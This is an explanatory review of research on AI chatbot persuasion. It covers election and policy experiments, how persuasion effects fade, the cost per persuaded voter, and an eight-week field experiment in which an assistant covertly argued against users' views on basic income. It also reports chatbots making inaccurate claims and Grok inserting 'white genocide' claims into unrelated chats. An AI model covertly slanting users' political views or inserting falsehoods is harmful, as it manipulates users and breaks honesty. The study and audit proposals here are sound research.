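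The election experiments don't show an advantage for falsehood either. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that chatbots for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. In the United States, the chatbot for Trump raised his vote share by 1.4 points and the one for Harris raised hers by 2.1, but in Canada the right-leaning candidate's chatbot had the larger effect.

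Facts matter less for getting people to act. The fact-heavy strategy was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign petitions, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points.

### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can argue against falsehoods as well as for them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone with average belief below about two-thirds of people who had no such conversation.

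Chatbots are persuasive because they readily use facts, which probably helps them talk people out of conspiracy theories. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may have many specific reasons for it, and a friend is unlikely to know how to answer them all. But other researchers have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on who writes the chatbot's instructions.

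An AI's persuasiveness also depends on whether people think it is fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants saw it as politically biased. If a company were caught slanting its assistant, the assistant could therefore also become worse at correcting falsehoods.

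### What remains after the experiment

Most of the effect fades, though some of it can last for months:

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36 to 42% |
| US presidential election (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third |
| US immigration policy (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | About 40 to 57%, depending on the measure |
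| UK policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Donations to charity (same study) | About four and a half months | None that the researchers could detect |

In the fourth row, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To win votes, a campaign would therefore have to talk to people shortly before the election or talk to them repeatedly.

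The starting figures may also be too high for everyday life, where people would hear from the other side and could close the window. Participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and had few distractions. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to influence election results much in the near future, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

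Participants in the election studies knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have made persuasion harder. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The researchers briefly warned some participants that chatbots may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by about half. A covert persuader would give no such warning, but would have to be subtler to stay covert.

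### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Participants in a survey experiment are certain to receive the message, but a campaign has to pay to reach people. To estimate that cost, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Including about five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68.

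In their survey experiment, a conversation still raised support for one immigration policy by about 5 points five weeks later. That is one extra supporter for every 20 conversations, or $74 per persuaded voter. The researchers made the same calculation for two other ways of recruiting people and for a video ad:

| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
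| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on the third column. The video also produced an effect of about 5 points in the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of that effect would remain in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The median answer was 14%. With that figure, the video ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive. The newest models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, which would lower the chatbot's cost, but probably not by that much.

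Few people accepted the invitation, even when offered money. The paid ad reached 8,253 people, and only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign that showed the ad to 130 million Americans would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. The survey site had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 votes.

### People who already use an assistant

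The company that runs an AI assistant could try to influence its users without buying ads, because they come to it on their own. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News gives for late February. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides in a political contest use the same models, the companies behind them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

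In one clumsy case in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed quickly. A more careful attempt might be harder to spot. Velez and colleagues ran the best test so far of how well such an attempt would work.

The researchers built their own assistant, which could search the web and handle ordinary tasks, and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

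The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to many everyday questions about jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. More controversial subjects came up even less often, and abortion featured in only 0.04% of conversations.

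Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved even those who received it by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden version, compared with 212 in the open one. The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants gave their views immediately afterward. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, though the researchers caution against reading this comparison as causal.

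Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. They are right about the effect per person, but the total effect also depends on the number of people reached. If an assistant with 100 million users raised support for a policy by 1 point, it would win over a million people. Open conversations with an effect of 21 points would have to reach about 4.8 million people to do the same. However, the 1-point estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the weekly surveys showed no clear increase in the effect over time.

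Users can also raise politics themselves, which gives an assistant a much better opening to persuade them. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of US conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But if 0.5% of OpenAI's weekly users asked about an election, that would be 6 million people a week. Those who ask are probably more interested in politics than most, and so harder to persuade.

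A company that tried this would risk annoying its customers. Participants with the persuasive assistant were somewhat more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it significantly less during the experiment, so the company may lose less business than their answers suggest.

### Three ways AI could mislead people

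Viral falsehood, targeted conversation and a slanted assistant are different threats, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

| | Viral falsehood | Targeted conversation | Slant in a widely used assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it assumes | People repost falsehoods eagerly, and many who see them believe them | A campaign can get enough people to talk to its chatbot | A company can tilt its answers without driving users away |
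| Evidence for it | Larger false cascades in the 2018 Twitter data; a modest lead for AI-generated posts over other misleading posts on X | Shifts of around 10 points on policy issues and 2 to 4 on US presidential candidates | Over a billion weekly users; a small effect in an eight-week field experiment |
| Evidence against it | Conflicting results in other samples; low exposure for most people in 2020 | Few people accept an invitation to chat, and most of the effect fades | The subject seldom comes up, and some users notice the bias |
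| What to measure | The share of all views that goes to false posts | The cost of starting a conversation, and how many people political chatbots reach | Changes in assistants' answers to the same political questions |

The measurements in the last row are not interchangeable. A platform could find that false posts get a small, stable share of views while a campaign's chatbot talks to thousands of people in private messages. Researchers who track only how persuasive new models are would miss a cheap way of starting conversations that makes even a mediocre chatbot effective.

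Slant should be the easiest to check from outside, because an assistant can persuade people only through its answers. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that ask the same questions repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. A broad lean to the left or right would be easier to find because it would affect many answers. But their own assistant argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on what each person already thought. An auditor who opened a new account and asked neutral questions could easily miss that, so audits would also need accounts that represent users with different political views and contain a few weeks of ordinary conversation.
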